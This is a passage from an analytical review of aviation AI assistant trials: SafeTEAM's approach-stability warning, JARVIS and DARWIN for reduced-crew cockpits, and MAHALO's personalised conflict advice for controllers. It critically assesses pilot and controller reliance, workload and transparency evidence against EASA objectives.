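| Total | 8 | 16 | 24 |

The model missed seven of the eight unstable approaches. Its estimated probability of a stable approach ranged only from 94% to 99%, even for the approaches that went wrong. Its predictions of a stable approach were right in 15 of 22 cases (68%), compared with 97% in the airline data.

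One pilot went around, on the approach that the model had correctly flagged. The pilot wrote afterwards that they were already deciding to go around and that the warning helped confirm the decision. The pilots continued the other seven unstable approaches, although the trial's definition required a go-around. Some may have had a legitimate reason, because the information sheet asked pilots to follow their own airline's procedures. An airline that uses the foundation's wider speed limit would have accepted some approaches that the trial counted as unstable.

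Beller and colleagues claim in their summary that the results support the assistant's safety benefit, especially for go-around decisions, but they accept in their discussion that the data do not allow a quantitative analysis of those decisions. The more cautious view is right, because a single go-around by a pilot who was already inclined to go around is almost no evidence of the assistant's effect.

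The paper also does not report how many of the eight unstable approaches occurred with the assistant on, so readers cannot compare, even roughly, how often pilots continued unstable approaches with and without it.

### How the pilots rated the approaches

The analyses of workload and situation awareness use ratings from four pilots. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect.

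| Average rating | Without assistant | With assistant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 20) | 6.51 | 7.85 | 14.2% |
| Situation awareness (1 to 11) | 8.19 | 9.56 | 1.3% |

Workload was slightly higher with the assistant, but the difference could easily be chance, especially since six of the 24 workload ratings were incomplete. Beller and colleagues describe the assistant as apparently neutral for workload. This claim is stronger than the data support, because they are also compatible with a real increase.

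The rise in situation awareness, which looks like the trial's best result, is hard to explain. Four pilots each flew three assisted approaches, 12 in total, and the assistant gave at most two warnings. In at least ten assisted approaches, the pilots therefore saw nothing they would not have seen without it. The rating still rose, most of all on the easy Standard approaches, where it went from 8.00 to 9.92.

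Beller and colleagues suggest that even simple feedback may direct pilots' attention to possible deviations. Knowing that a system is monitoring the approach could have that effect even when no message appears. But it could also make pilots feel well informed without knowing any more, and the system missed most unstable approaches in this trial. Ratings alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could have tested them by pausing the simulator, asking pilots for the current speed and its trend, and checking the answers against the recording.

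The pilots' stability ratings agreed only weakly with the model's predictions. The correlation was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and could have arisen by chance. Agreement was no closer when pilots could see the assistant's display. This comparison was the trial's closest test of reliance, because the ratings of pilots who relied on the assistant should have moved towards its predictions. However, the assistant gave only two warnings, so pilots had little to follow.

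Comparing the pilots' ratings with the flight recordings would have been more useful, because the ratings could show whether pilots had noticed that the seven approaches they continued were unstable. A better warning might help if they had rated these approaches as stable, but if they knew the approaches were unstable and continued anyway, a prediction would have told them little. The team collected the data for this comparison but did not report it.

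The usability scores available from three pilots were 65, 77.5 and 85 out of 100. Their average of 75.8 counts as good on the usual scale. Pilots also answered a question about how much the assistant influenced their decision to go around, but the results don't include those scores.

### What pilots said in debriefing

The interviews explain the assistant's weaknesses better than the ratings do. Every published quotation comes from one of two pilots, so the comments are useful for improving the design but do not represent a consensus. The researchers used an OpenAI language model to help sort the transcripts into themes, then checked and corrected them.

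Both pilots thought the warning, given at four miles, came too late. One described it as little more than preparation for a go-around, and the other asked for it at six miles. The four-mile distance had come from earlier research with users, so letting pilots fly with the tool gave a different answer from asking users about its design.

One pilot wanted the message to name the problem, such as speed or descent path, because working out what is wrong takes about three more seconds, an eighth of the time available before the gate. He thought the worst case would be a false warning during a busy approach, because a pilot searching for a fault that doesn't exist might neglect something else. Other pilots worried that more detail would clutter the display.

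The proposed traffic light, with green for stable, yellow for caution and red for a go-around, would create a new risk. A pilot might not think about the absence of a message in the current design, but a green light would indicate that the approach is fine. Based on the model's original test figures, the green light could appear on almost half of all unstable approaches.

### What the regulators found

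The international arm of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) reviewed the cockpit assistant in SafeTEAM's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), shortly before the trial results appeared. EASA staff had joined the first planning workshop, but the review does not check the assistant against any EASA objective. It refers instead to five ICAO principles on human performance, one of which is that people weigh risks and make trade-offs, and postpones assessing the assistant against them until it is more mature.

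The objectives in EASA's concept paper can still be applied to what the trial found. The assistant only analyses information, which would make it Level 1A and put it outside the human factors chapter. But "STABILIZE" is also an instruction, so a reviewer in doubt would have to assume Level 1B. In that case, these objectives would matter most:

| Objective | What it requires | Evidence from SafeTEAM |
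|---|---|---|
| EXP-12 | An explanation that lets the pilot judge the output | The message gives no reason, and pilots asked for one |
| EXP-15 | An explanation at the right time | Pilots found four miles too late even for the warning itself |
| EXP-18 | Training for low confidence or conditions outside the design range | The display shows neither, although the model learned from a different aircraft |
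| ET-02 | No risk of over-reliance | The trial did not test it |

The CAA's reviewers also noted that the model's data came from a few airlines and airports and one family of aircraft, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown. They added that the assistant doesn't suggest corrective actions, such as using the speed brakes. SafeTEAM reports that pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to respond, so the reviewers called the assistant "nice to have". They recommended simulator studies with pilots of varied backgrounds and experience, and thought it was too early to take a regulatory position.

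The focus groups' confidence is hard to reconcile with the trial, in which pilots continued seven of eight unstable approaches. They may well have recognised the problem each time, but that did not lead them to go around.

The reviewers also omit the risk of over-reliance on the cockpit assistant, though they warn of it for the other two assistants. They discuss only the danger that pilots who find the cockpit assistant unreliable will ignore it. For the drone tool, they point out that users might mistake areas without traffic data for areas of low risk. A pilot could make a similar mistake by taking the absence of a warning as evidence of a stable approach.

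### Could the trial have detected over-reliance?

A pilot who relies too much on a false "stable" prediction continues an unstable approach because no warning has appeared. The pilots in the trial continued all seven approaches on which this could have happened, but the trial cannot show whether the assistant influenced them. The assistant may have been off during some of those approaches, and the pilots might have continued the others without it too. Nobody controlled when the model would miss a problem, so there were no matching approaches without the assistant to compare with the missed warnings.

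One more condition would have made that comparison possible. The approach would look normal at four miles, and then a growing tailwind would make it difficult to stay within the limits at the gate. Each pilot would fly it once with the assistant on but giving no warning, and once without the assistant, on different runways and in random order. The assistant could realistically miss such an approach because the model cannot take account of what happens after the four-mile point. The condition would also need little new equipment, because the team already controlled the wind and a researcher could block the signal that the model's computer sends to the display to trigger the warning.

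The pilots would first need a few approaches on which the assistant correctly warned them, or they would have no reason to attach any meaning to its silence. A small label showing that the assistant is active would also help, because a silent assistant looks the same as one that is switched off.

The team would then count go-arounds and record the height at which each pilot began to correct the speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 20 pilots go around without the assistant, but only 9 of the same 20 do so when it is on and silent. This difference would be evidence that the assistant's silence discourages go-arounds. If the number of go-arounds were about equal but pilots began correcting 200 feet lower with the assistant on, they would be waiting for the warning before acting.

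At 15 minutes per approach, the new condition would have added half an hour to each session, plus the time for the correct warnings. The trial would then have tested for the effect, although five pilots would still have been too few to measure it with any precision.

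## JARVIS and DARWIN: cockpit assistants for flying with fewer pilots

The European projects JARVIS and DARWIN develop assistants for cockpits where the second pilot's seat is sometimes or always empty. These assistants have to do part of the second pilot's work, including noticing the other pilot's mistakes. In SafeTEAM's simulator, by contrast, a researcher sat in the second seat and helped with the settings.

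### One pilot in cruise, or for the whole flight

EU rules require two pilots on every airline jet and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have approached EASA with two ideas for flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots handle take-off and landing, but one rests during cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight.

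Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under EASA's guidance, one pilot can take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. Under the manufacturers' proposal, the other pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours.

SESAR 3 JU, the partnership behind the EU's air traffic research, names three obstacles to flying with one pilot. The workload has to be manageable for one person even in the worst situation, something has to replace the second pilot's checks, and the system has to detect whether the pilot has become incapacitated. A Level 1 tool can help with the first two by giving advice. But an unconscious pilot can't act on advice, and an overloaded pilot may need the tool to do a task rather than suggest how to do it. DARWIN therefore aims for Level 2.

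Incapacitation arguably goes beyond Level 2 as well, because EASA's definition is based on a person being able to oversee the system and intervene. Nobody in the cockpit can do that if the only pilot is unconscious.

### What happened when the captain left

EASA commissioned a simulator study of extended minimum-crew flying without any new assistant. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In both, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger's condition changed several times before the doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. In the other, one hydraulic system failed between Scotland and Iceland, and a second failed as the captain sat down again. The lone pilot could call the captain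 back at any time, but the captain was supposed to stay out of all decisions for the first 15 minutes, as if still waking up.

The pilots who had flown alone rated their mental demand from 0 to 10:

| Scenario | Median while alone | Median after the captain resumed duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of being alone. The second column covers a later part of the same flight, with different tasks, and no crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain also began helping before the 15 minutes were up. Still, two pilots gave the hydraulic failures the maximum rating of 10 while alone. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this triggered a warning.

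The decisions are more informative than the ratings. In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of those the crew later changed that choice. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He realized his mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. An assistant could have flagged the closure, but it might not have given him a reason to talk through his plan.

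A second pilot does not guarantee a better choice. Two of the four changes took the aircraft to London, about an hour further away, although the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The crews had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which ruled out every nearer runway. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether the crews had left it out deliberately.

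In the wider project's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that extended minimum-crew flying was as safe as flying with two pilots. They found no technology or procedure that made up for the missing cross-checks. Equipment for detecting incapacitation was also less accurate than a fellow pilot, who took about 90 seconds on average to detect it in an earlier simulation. They noted that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, more than twice the waiting time in the A350 trial.

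That conclusion applies to current cockpits. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned support systems, so the researchers could not assess whether an assistant like JARVIS's or DARWIN's could close the gap. EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology makes normal two-pilot flying safer before it considers smaller crews.

### JARVIS: 21 pilots and three phases of flight

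JARVIS is developing three assistants, one each for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport staff. Collins Aerospace and Boeing built the cockpit version, the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA). CORDIS describes it as enabling reduced-crew and single-pilot operations.

DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, tested AIR-DA in its cockpit simulator in Braunschweig with the 21 commercial pilots mentioned earlier. The assistant did a different job in each phase of flight:

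| Phase | What AIR-DA did |
|---|---|
| Taxi and take-off | Followed the radio exchange with air traffic control and helped the pilot carry out instructions and clearances |
| Cruise | Supported the pilot's awareness of the situation and decisions about the rest of the flight |
| Arrival | Helped the pilot prepare for the approach and landing |

Every pilot faced one situation in each phase, once with AIR-DA and once without it. If all of them completed the programme, there were 126 runs. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and assessed workload and situation awareness. Afterwards, the pilots gave feedback on how they had used the assistant and how much they trusted it.

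DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025 and does not appear to have published results by early October 2026. The trial's design can be assessed, but the trial provides no evidence yet that AIR-DA helps or that pilots trust it appropriately.

When pilots fly each situation twice, a pilot who has already chosen an airport in the cruise situation knows much of the answer the second time. Rotating the order evens out practice on average, but the first decision still influences the second. SafeTEAM reduced this problem by using two versions of each approach. DLR does not explain in its description how JARVIS handled it.

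One of the trial's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to build sufficient trust. Comparing flights with and without AIR-DA cannot answer that. Researchers would have to vary the information pilots receive, for example by showing some only the assistant's suggestion and others its reasons and data sources as well. DLR mentions no such variation. The pilots' comments may still suggest what further information they wanted, but not whether they would use it to catch an error.

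The taxi phase would be a good place to test how pilots respond to a deliberate error in the assistant's display. For example, the controller could tell the pilot to stop before a runway, while the assistant gets the instruction wrong and displays a clearance to cross it. In a two-pilot crew, both pilots listen to the radio and one may object. A lone pilot has to notice that the display conflicts with what he remembers hearing, then ask the controller to repeat the instruction. Researchers would count how many pilots stop, ask or cross, with and without AIR-DA.

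### DARWIN: moving tasks between pilot and automation

DARWIN focuses on how tasks are divided. SESAR 3 JU's *DARWIN* lists the project's dates as June 2023 to May 2026 and its cost as €5.2 million, including €3.5 million from the EU. Honeywell led the project, which started with small commuter aircraft. The plan was to use the technology in large aircraft later.

DARWIN combines several systems, according to CORDIS's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload & Increasing collaboratioN*. A pilot-state monitor looks for drowsiness, sleep and obvious incapacitation. A task-load monitor estimates how demanding the flight is now and will become along the planned route. A reasoning platform supports decisions and explains them to the pilot. A teaming display lists the pending tasks and assigns each to the pilot or the automation.

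Suppose the task-load monitor predicts that in ten minutes a lone pilot will have to plan a route around a storm while talking to air traffic control. The display could move the radio calls to the automation. If the pilot would rather keep them, she can move them back by hand.

DLR (2025) tested two variants of the teaming display with 19 commercial pilots between 16 June and 11 July 2025:

| | Lower automation | Higher automation |
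|---|---|---|
| Changing who does a task | The pilot has to agree | The change takes effect without confirmation |
| Making a decision | The display offers several options | The display offers one recommendation to accept or reject |

Each pilot faced four situations with and without the display. DLR again used eye tracking and assessed workload and situation awareness, and also recorded the pilots' decisions about tasks. Four days after the last session, it announced that initial results showed the display could support extended minimum-crew and single-pilot flying. The announcement gives no scores and does not compare the two variants.

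Even with full results, that comparison would be hard to interpret because the variants differ in two ways. If pilots accepted more bad decisions with higher automation, it might be because they saw only one option or because they had lost track of which tasks were theirs. Testing all four combinations would separate these explanations, but with 19 pilots, each group would be small unless every pilot tried more than one combination.

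Before these tests, pilots had tried an interactive demonstrator of the task-sharing concept. CORDIS reports that it reached maturity level 4, meaning that the technology worked in a laboratory, but gives neither the number of pilots nor their results. It also says the task-load monitor needs to account better for multitasking and for the effort of switching between unrelated tasks. These gaps are serious because the tool itself reassigns tasks. Handing over the radio saves the pilot some work, but checking that the automation has taken it takes attention, possibly at the busiest moment.

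The flight trials in May 2025 consisted of four flights with four test pilots, who flew standard patterns and acted out the medical emergencies described earlier. When a pilot pretended to be drowsy, the system gave several levels of alert and took over tasks. If the pilot pretended to be incapacitated, it started an emergency automatic landing. DLR's *DARWIN* says the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload and safely support smaller crews. That claim is far too strong for four flights, especially since DLR's account gives no workload scores and describes no comparison flights without the system. The flights did show that the parts worked together in a real aircraft, which is a useful engineering result.

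DARWIN does not appear to have published findings from its final exercises in 2026. SESAR 3 JU named EASA as a partner when it introduced DARWIN, but its project page lists only Honeywell, DLR, Pipistrel and Eurocontrol as participants, so EASA's role is unclear. DARWIN aligned its teaming concept with EASA's guidance, but EASA does not appear to have published an assessment of the assistant against its own human factors objectives.

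### Which crew makes a fair comparison

DARWIN promised that safety would be at least as high as in what CORDIS calls "operations with a full crew", and workload no higher. According to DLR, the simulator trials in both projects compared pilots with an assistant to pilots without one. This is a fair test of whether the assistant helps, but the wrong comparison for deciding whether one pilot is enough, because no airline may fly a large jet with one unaided pilot today.

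Invented numbers can show the difference. Researchers plant the same 20 errors, such as a misheard clearance or a closed airport, in three sets of flights. Lone pilots catch 9 of them, lone pilots with an assistant catch 14, and two-pilot crews without an assistant catch 18. A project could truthfully report that its assistant helped lone pilots catch over 50% more errors. Replacing the second pilot with the assistant would still triple the number missed, from 2 to 6.

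To test DARWIN's promise, researchers would need two-pilot crews to fly the same scenarios. This is expensive because 20 crews require 40 pilots. DLR has run trials with full crews before. In its *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), seven two-pilot crews used an app to choose an alternative airport after a technical problem, and 11 of the 14 pilots said the app helped them decide faster.

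EASA's policy calls for another comparison, between two pilots with the assistant and two without it. The assistant could look almost useless in that comparison if the second pilot already catches most of the same errors. Researchers should therefore also record which errors the assistant flagged before either pilot did. That would give a first indication of what it could contribute in a cockpit with one pilot.

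### Trust when nobody else is checking

Suppose each pilot has a 20% chance of following a piece of wrong advice. If two pilots judged it independently, both would follow it only 4% of the time. But they look at the same screen and influence each other, so the chance that both follow it is probably between 4% and 20%. The same over-reliance, and the same trust score, is therefore more dangerous with one pilot than with two.

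Using the assistant to check the pilot does not fully solve this. An assistant that recommends a closed airport because its data are out of date will probably also approve the pilot's decision to go there. A useful cross-check needs a separate source of information, or at least a way to detect outdated data.

The decisions and eye movements recorded for JARVIS could show whether pilots checked AIR-DA's suggestions before acting on them. But DLR does not mention planting any errors, so these records may not reveal over-reliance.

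DARWIN's higher-automation variant needs a different test, because the pilot can rely on it by doing nothing. Researchers could pause the simulator just after the display has reassigned a task and ask the pilot who is responsible for it. This could show that a pilot wrongly believes the automation is monitoring the fuel, which a trust questionnaire would miss. Researchers could also assign a task to the wrong party and time how long the pilot takes to correct the assignment.

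Most of the pilot-state monitor's alarms could be false, because sudden incapacitation is so rare. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If a monitor caught every case but gave one false alarm per 100,000 over the same exposure, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The aircraft could then start an emergency landing when the pilot was merely looking down. Four flights with acted emergencies cannot show how often that would happen.

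### The unions' case and the projects' reply

Pilots' unions have campaigned together against smaller crews since June 2023. ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) gives the American union's view that two pilots' shared expertise and judgment are irreplaceable. The European Cockpit Association's *Pilots from ECA take a stand against Single Pilot flights* (2024) stresses that pilots monitor each other as well as fly. Its slogan, "One Means None", expresses the fear that a lone pilot may become unable to fly, leaving nobody to take over.

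Niles points out in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* that the unions also have jobs to protect. But the research that EASA commissioned supports their two main safety arguments, on cross-checking and incapacitation. The researchers assessed current technology, so their work does not support the claim that a second pilot can never be replaced.

In The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit labelled ‘gamble with safety’*, Airbus says that new tools would let pilots balance work and rest better on long flights. Rutten and colleagues agree that pilots would have more opportunities to rest, but could not tell whether they would be less tired.

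JARVIS's coordinator, Stefano Riverso of Collins Aerospace, gives a different answer in CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*: the assistants "don't replace humans, but collaborate with them". That is true of the pilot who stays in the cockpit, but the unions object to removing the other pilot, and JARVIS itself presents AIR-DA as a step towards doing so. DARWIN's promise to match the safety of a full crew is a better reply because researchers can test it, though the published trials have not yet done so.

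## MAHALO: whether controllers accept an AI's advice

The cockpit trials compared flights with and without an assistant. MAHALO, a SESAR project that ended in November 2022, gave air traffic controllers advice in every run of its main experiment and varied the type of advice. The project investigated whether an AI tool should solve traffic problems the way its user would, or solve them differently and show the reasons.

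### Two safe answers to one conflict

Controllers who handle aircraft in cruise keep them at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict arises when two aircraft are on course to break both limits. The controller has to notice this early (conflict detection) and then turn one of the aircraft or change its altitude or speed (conflict resolution).

A conflict between aircraft usually has more than one safe solution. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are going to cross. One controller turns the second aircraft to the right so that it passes eight miles behind the first. A colleague turns the first aircraft slightly to the left and accepts six miles. Both solutions are legal, and the second probably uses less fuel.

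Conformance is how closely an AI tool's advice matches the controller's own way of solving the conflict. A tool that proposes six miles has high conformance for the colleague and low conformance for the first controller. Transparency is how much the display reveals about the reasons for the advice. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, nicknamed the four combinations of high or low conformance and transparency. With high conformance, the tool does the right thing, and it is "perfect" if the controller understands why and "confusing" if not. With low conformance, it is "peculiar" if the controller understands it and "stupid" if not. These labels fit only if the controller's own solution is right, which it may not be.

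An earlier project, MUFASA, had given 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions as advice. The controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster. But they sometimes rejected their own solutions when they believed automation had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran a follow-up study with 14 controllers to find out why.

### Learning each controller's style

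MAHALO replaced the replays with models of each controller's preferences. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report results for 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two whose data contained errors. The Italians averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedes 16.5.

In a first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts without advice. The researchers presented six different conflicts six times each, rotating the map to disguise the repetition. Every conflict involved two aircraft at the same altitude that would have collided if nobody intervened. Each run lasted two and a half minutes at double speed.

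The team then built three advisers:

| Adviser | Basis for its advice |
|---|---|
| Personal | Patterns in the individual controller's own solutions |
| Group | A machine learning model trained on the solutions of many controllers |
| Optimal | A model trained to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, without using any controller's solutions |

The personal adviser did not work as planned. Machine learning needs far more examples than one controller can produce in three hours, so the researchers looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and wrote the personal advice from those. But most controllers were not very consistent. When they faced the same conflict six times, they varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much distance they left between the aircraft.

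### The main experiment

The same controllers returned four to six weeks later. They now supervised an automated agent that did the routine work, such as handing aircraft over to the next sector. When it detected a conflict, it proposed a new heading for one aircraft and the controller had to respond. The display took one of three forms:

- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line plus a diagram marking the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict
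- the line, the diagram and a short text that gave the reasons and the separation the adviser was aiming for

Three advisers and three displays make nine combinations. Each controller tested all nine in two conflicts, one with the aircraft crossing at 68 degrees (A) and one at 134 degrees (B). Each controller therefore completed 18 runs, in varying order.

Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and work with the other aircraft. Italian controllers could not do this even if they thought the advice was for the wrong aircraft, so acceptance does not mean quite the same thing in the two countries.

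The simulator recorded the controller's response, how long it took, and how far the controller changed the separation that the adviser had aimed for. It then paused while the controller rated their agreement with the advice, its similarity to their own solution, and how well they understood it. At the end of the run, the controller rated their workload from 0 to 100. None of the seven measures was a trust rating, although CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* includes trust in the project's research question.

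### What controllers accepted

Controllers preferred different advisers in different tests. The table lists only statistically significant differences, meaning those that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

| Test | Agreement ratings | Response to the advice | Workload ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimal highest | Usually accepted optimal advice unchanged, nudged the rest | No difference |
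| Italy, B | Depended on the display | No difference | Rose from personal to group to optimal |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimal above group | Usually accepted personal advice unchanged, often altered the rest | No difference |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group above optimal | Usually accepted personal and group advice unchanged, often altered optimal | No difference |

The most surprising result is in the first row. Italian controllers preferred the optimal adviser to the personal one, even though only the personal one was based on their work. With the simplest display, they also rated the optimal advice as closer than the personal advice to their own solution.

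This result probably reflects the personal adviser more than the controllers. Six inconsistent solutions are a poor basis for predicting a seventh, so the "personal" condition may not have achieved high conformance. The optimal adviser also differed between the countries. In Italy it gave advice early and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden it gave advice later and aimed for about 10.5 miles, roughly twice the legal minimum, and controllers often reduced the distance.

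Westin and colleagues therefore measured conformance another way. They split the controllers in each country into two equal groups by how close their usual separation in the first session was to the separation the optimal adviser aimed for. In the Italian conflict B, with the fullest display, the median change to the advised separation was 0 miles in the closer group and 2.57 miles in the other. In the Swedish conflict B, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

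That result is partly circular, since people who like a certain distance will leave it alone. But it does show that a preference measured weeks earlier predicted what controllers did. The ratings support the same conclusion, but less certainly. With seven measures, four tests and three displays, there are 84 possible comparisons between the groups, of which about four would be significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, and in ten of them the closer group responded more favourably. Because the measures overlap and each group had only seven or nine people, this is moderate evidence that separation distance matters to acceptance. The main results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. CORDIS describes them more accurately as "not in a uniform direction".

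### Why more explanation did not raise acceptance

The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice when the display explained more. They found no overall effect of the display, and the weak trend they saw was in the opposite direction. In the Italian conflict B, agreement with the group advice rose as the display explained more, but agreement with the personal and optimal advice fell.

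Westin and colleagues think the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to compare the AI's target separation with their own. A controller who prefers eight miles of separation may accept advice shown as a line on the screen, but object when text gives the target as six. The researchers conclude that transparency should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, whether or not they then accept it. EASA's objective EXP-12 has the same aim.

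The trial could not show whether the displays achieved this. Even when Swedish controllers saw only the line, they mostly rated their understanding of the personal advice 5 or 6 out of 6, which left little room for improvement. Asking controllers to state the adviser's target separation, or to predict its next suggestion, would have tested their understanding directly.

The researchers also do not describe planting any errors in the advice, and without such errors the trial could not measure over-reliance. CORDIS says that more transparency should lower acceptance when an adviser works badly, but presents this only as a thought experiment. The researchers could have tested it by adding one condition, such as advice based on an outdated altitude while the radar label showed the correct one.

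### Where ratings and behaviour differed

Agreement ratings and behaviour roughly matched in three of the four tests, but not in the Swedish conflict A. There, controllers agreed significantly more with the optimal advice than with the group advice, yet they changed the separation by an average of 2.02 miles after optimal advice, 1.45 after group advice and 0.70 after personal advice. The differences between pairs of advice types were not significant, so the order could be partly chance, but high agreement clearly did not mean that controllers left the optimal advice unchanged.

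One plausible reason is that controllers approved of the turn but not its size. The optimal adviser aimed for 10.7 miles in this conflict, and a controller could rate its advice highly for choosing the right aircraft and direction while still thinking the turn went too far. A trial that used only questionnaires would have ranked the optimal and personal advisers about equal, even though controllers would have repeatedly corrected the optimal one in service.

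Workload ratings alone would have been even less informative. They differed in only one of the four tests, and in that test no pair of advisers differed significantly. A team that asked only about workload would have concluded that the choice of adviser hardly mattered, although controllers' responses differed in three tests.

The recordings also don't show why a controller changed a suggestion by five degrees. The controller may distrust the advice, prefer a different solution, or want to feel in charge. Controllers had to compare every suggestion with their own plan, which they don't have to do without an adviser. CORDIS notes that this comparison can add to their workload, and that such tools may steer people towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's advisers always turned a single aircraft, which did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both a little.

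### The guidelines and a second use case

Cocchioni and colleagues turned the results into 20 guidelines. Some follow closely from the data, such as personalising target separation first. Others are sensible but untested, such as giving advice before the controller has decided what to do.

A few of the conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports. One is that advice based on group preferences brings no added benefit, though Swedish controllers clearly preferred it to the optimal advice in conflict B. Another, in the discussion, is that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing. This is little help to controllers, because they need some way to tell whether the system is right in a given case.

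The team then tried the guidelines on HAIKU's assistant for managing drones and air taxis. They used a version that also drew on ARTIMATION, a parallel SESAR project on explanations (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*). The guidelines helped the designers assign standard tasks to the assistant and high-level decisions to a human coordinator, who also responds to emergencies with the assistant's support.

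According to the paper, this demonstrates that the guidelines apply beyond conflict resolution. But no coordinator had tried the assistant yet, so the exercise shows only that designers could use the guidelines. Personalisation is also difficult in city air traffic because hardly anyone does the coordinator's job yet, so there are no established habits for a model to learn. The paper reports that EASA experts who saw the guidelines found them useful because they added detail on what front-line operators need from an explanation.

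### What later studies found

MAHALO and ARTIMATION both assumed that controllers want explanations. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they do. Each controller imagined an AI tool proposing a solution to a conflict in a busy sector, then considered the solution from 11 points of view, such as checking its safety or learning from it.

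All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment. Seven would need no explanation in that case, and the eighth wanted one available on request. When they disagreed with the advice, only half wanted an explanation. They most wanted explanations for tasks away from live traffic. All eight wanted them for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Five saw no use for explanations when they doubted the tool itself, and one said they would also doubt any explanation from a tool they distrusted.

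These are predictions about an imaginary tool, so they are weaker evidence than MAHALO's recordings, but they suggest where over-reliance could go unnoticed. If the controller and the tool make the same mistake, the controller will take the agreement as confirmation and not ask for the explanation that might have exposed the mistake. Trials that plant errors should therefore include cases where the wrong answer is also the one most controllers would think of first.

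*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) compared a solution shown alone with a "heat map" that coloured safe route changes green and unsafe ones red. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of training. The participants and displays match those in ARTIMATION's experiment, so the data are probably older than the publication date suggests.

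| Measure | Result with the heat map |
|---|---|
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher, but only just significant (4.8% probability by chance) |
| Expected effect on own performance | No difference (62%) |
| Workload estimated from brain activity | Lower |
| Interviews | Students liked it; experts preferred the bare solution |

The experts worried that the heat map's colours would clutter the radar screen and hide important information. The analysis of the ratings found no significant difference between experts and students in how the heat map affected willingness to use the tool, but with about ten people in each group, it could easily have missed one. A developer who relied on the questionnaire might have put the heat map on an operational display, whereas the participants thought it better suited to training and planning. The lower workload is also ambiguous, since it could mean people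 examined the solution less.

In the most recent study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two automated agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account, which let the controllers criticise the agents more precisely. For example, they saw that one agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Procter and colleagues found that an agent could be safe and easy to follow and still not earn trust if it fell short of the controllers' professional standards.

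The study is preliminary and gives neither the number of controllers nor any trust scores, but it suggests a more practical target for conformance than MAHALO's. Individual controllers were too inconsistent for a model to learn to copy them from a few dozen conflicts. They may agree much more on what counts as poor controlling, and a developer could test a tool against that standard before any controller uses it.

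## LOKI and NATS: AI that does part of a controller's work

Controllers in MAHALO could change a suggestion before it reached an aircraft, but the digital controller from DLR's LOKI project instructs aircraft itself, without needing a person's approval. In Britain, the air traffic control company NATS and two research partners have tested software agents with a similar purpose, using an examination for trainee controllers. Researchers have also spent time in British operations rooms to learn how controllers handle the imperfect tools they already have.

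### From two controllers to one

In Europe, two controllers usually run each sector, or block of airspace. The radar controller instructs the pilots and keeps aircraft apart, and the planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. Europe is about 700 controllers short, according to *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues. DLR therefore wants to use automation so that one person can do both jobs. Controllers already work alone in quiet periods, such as at night.

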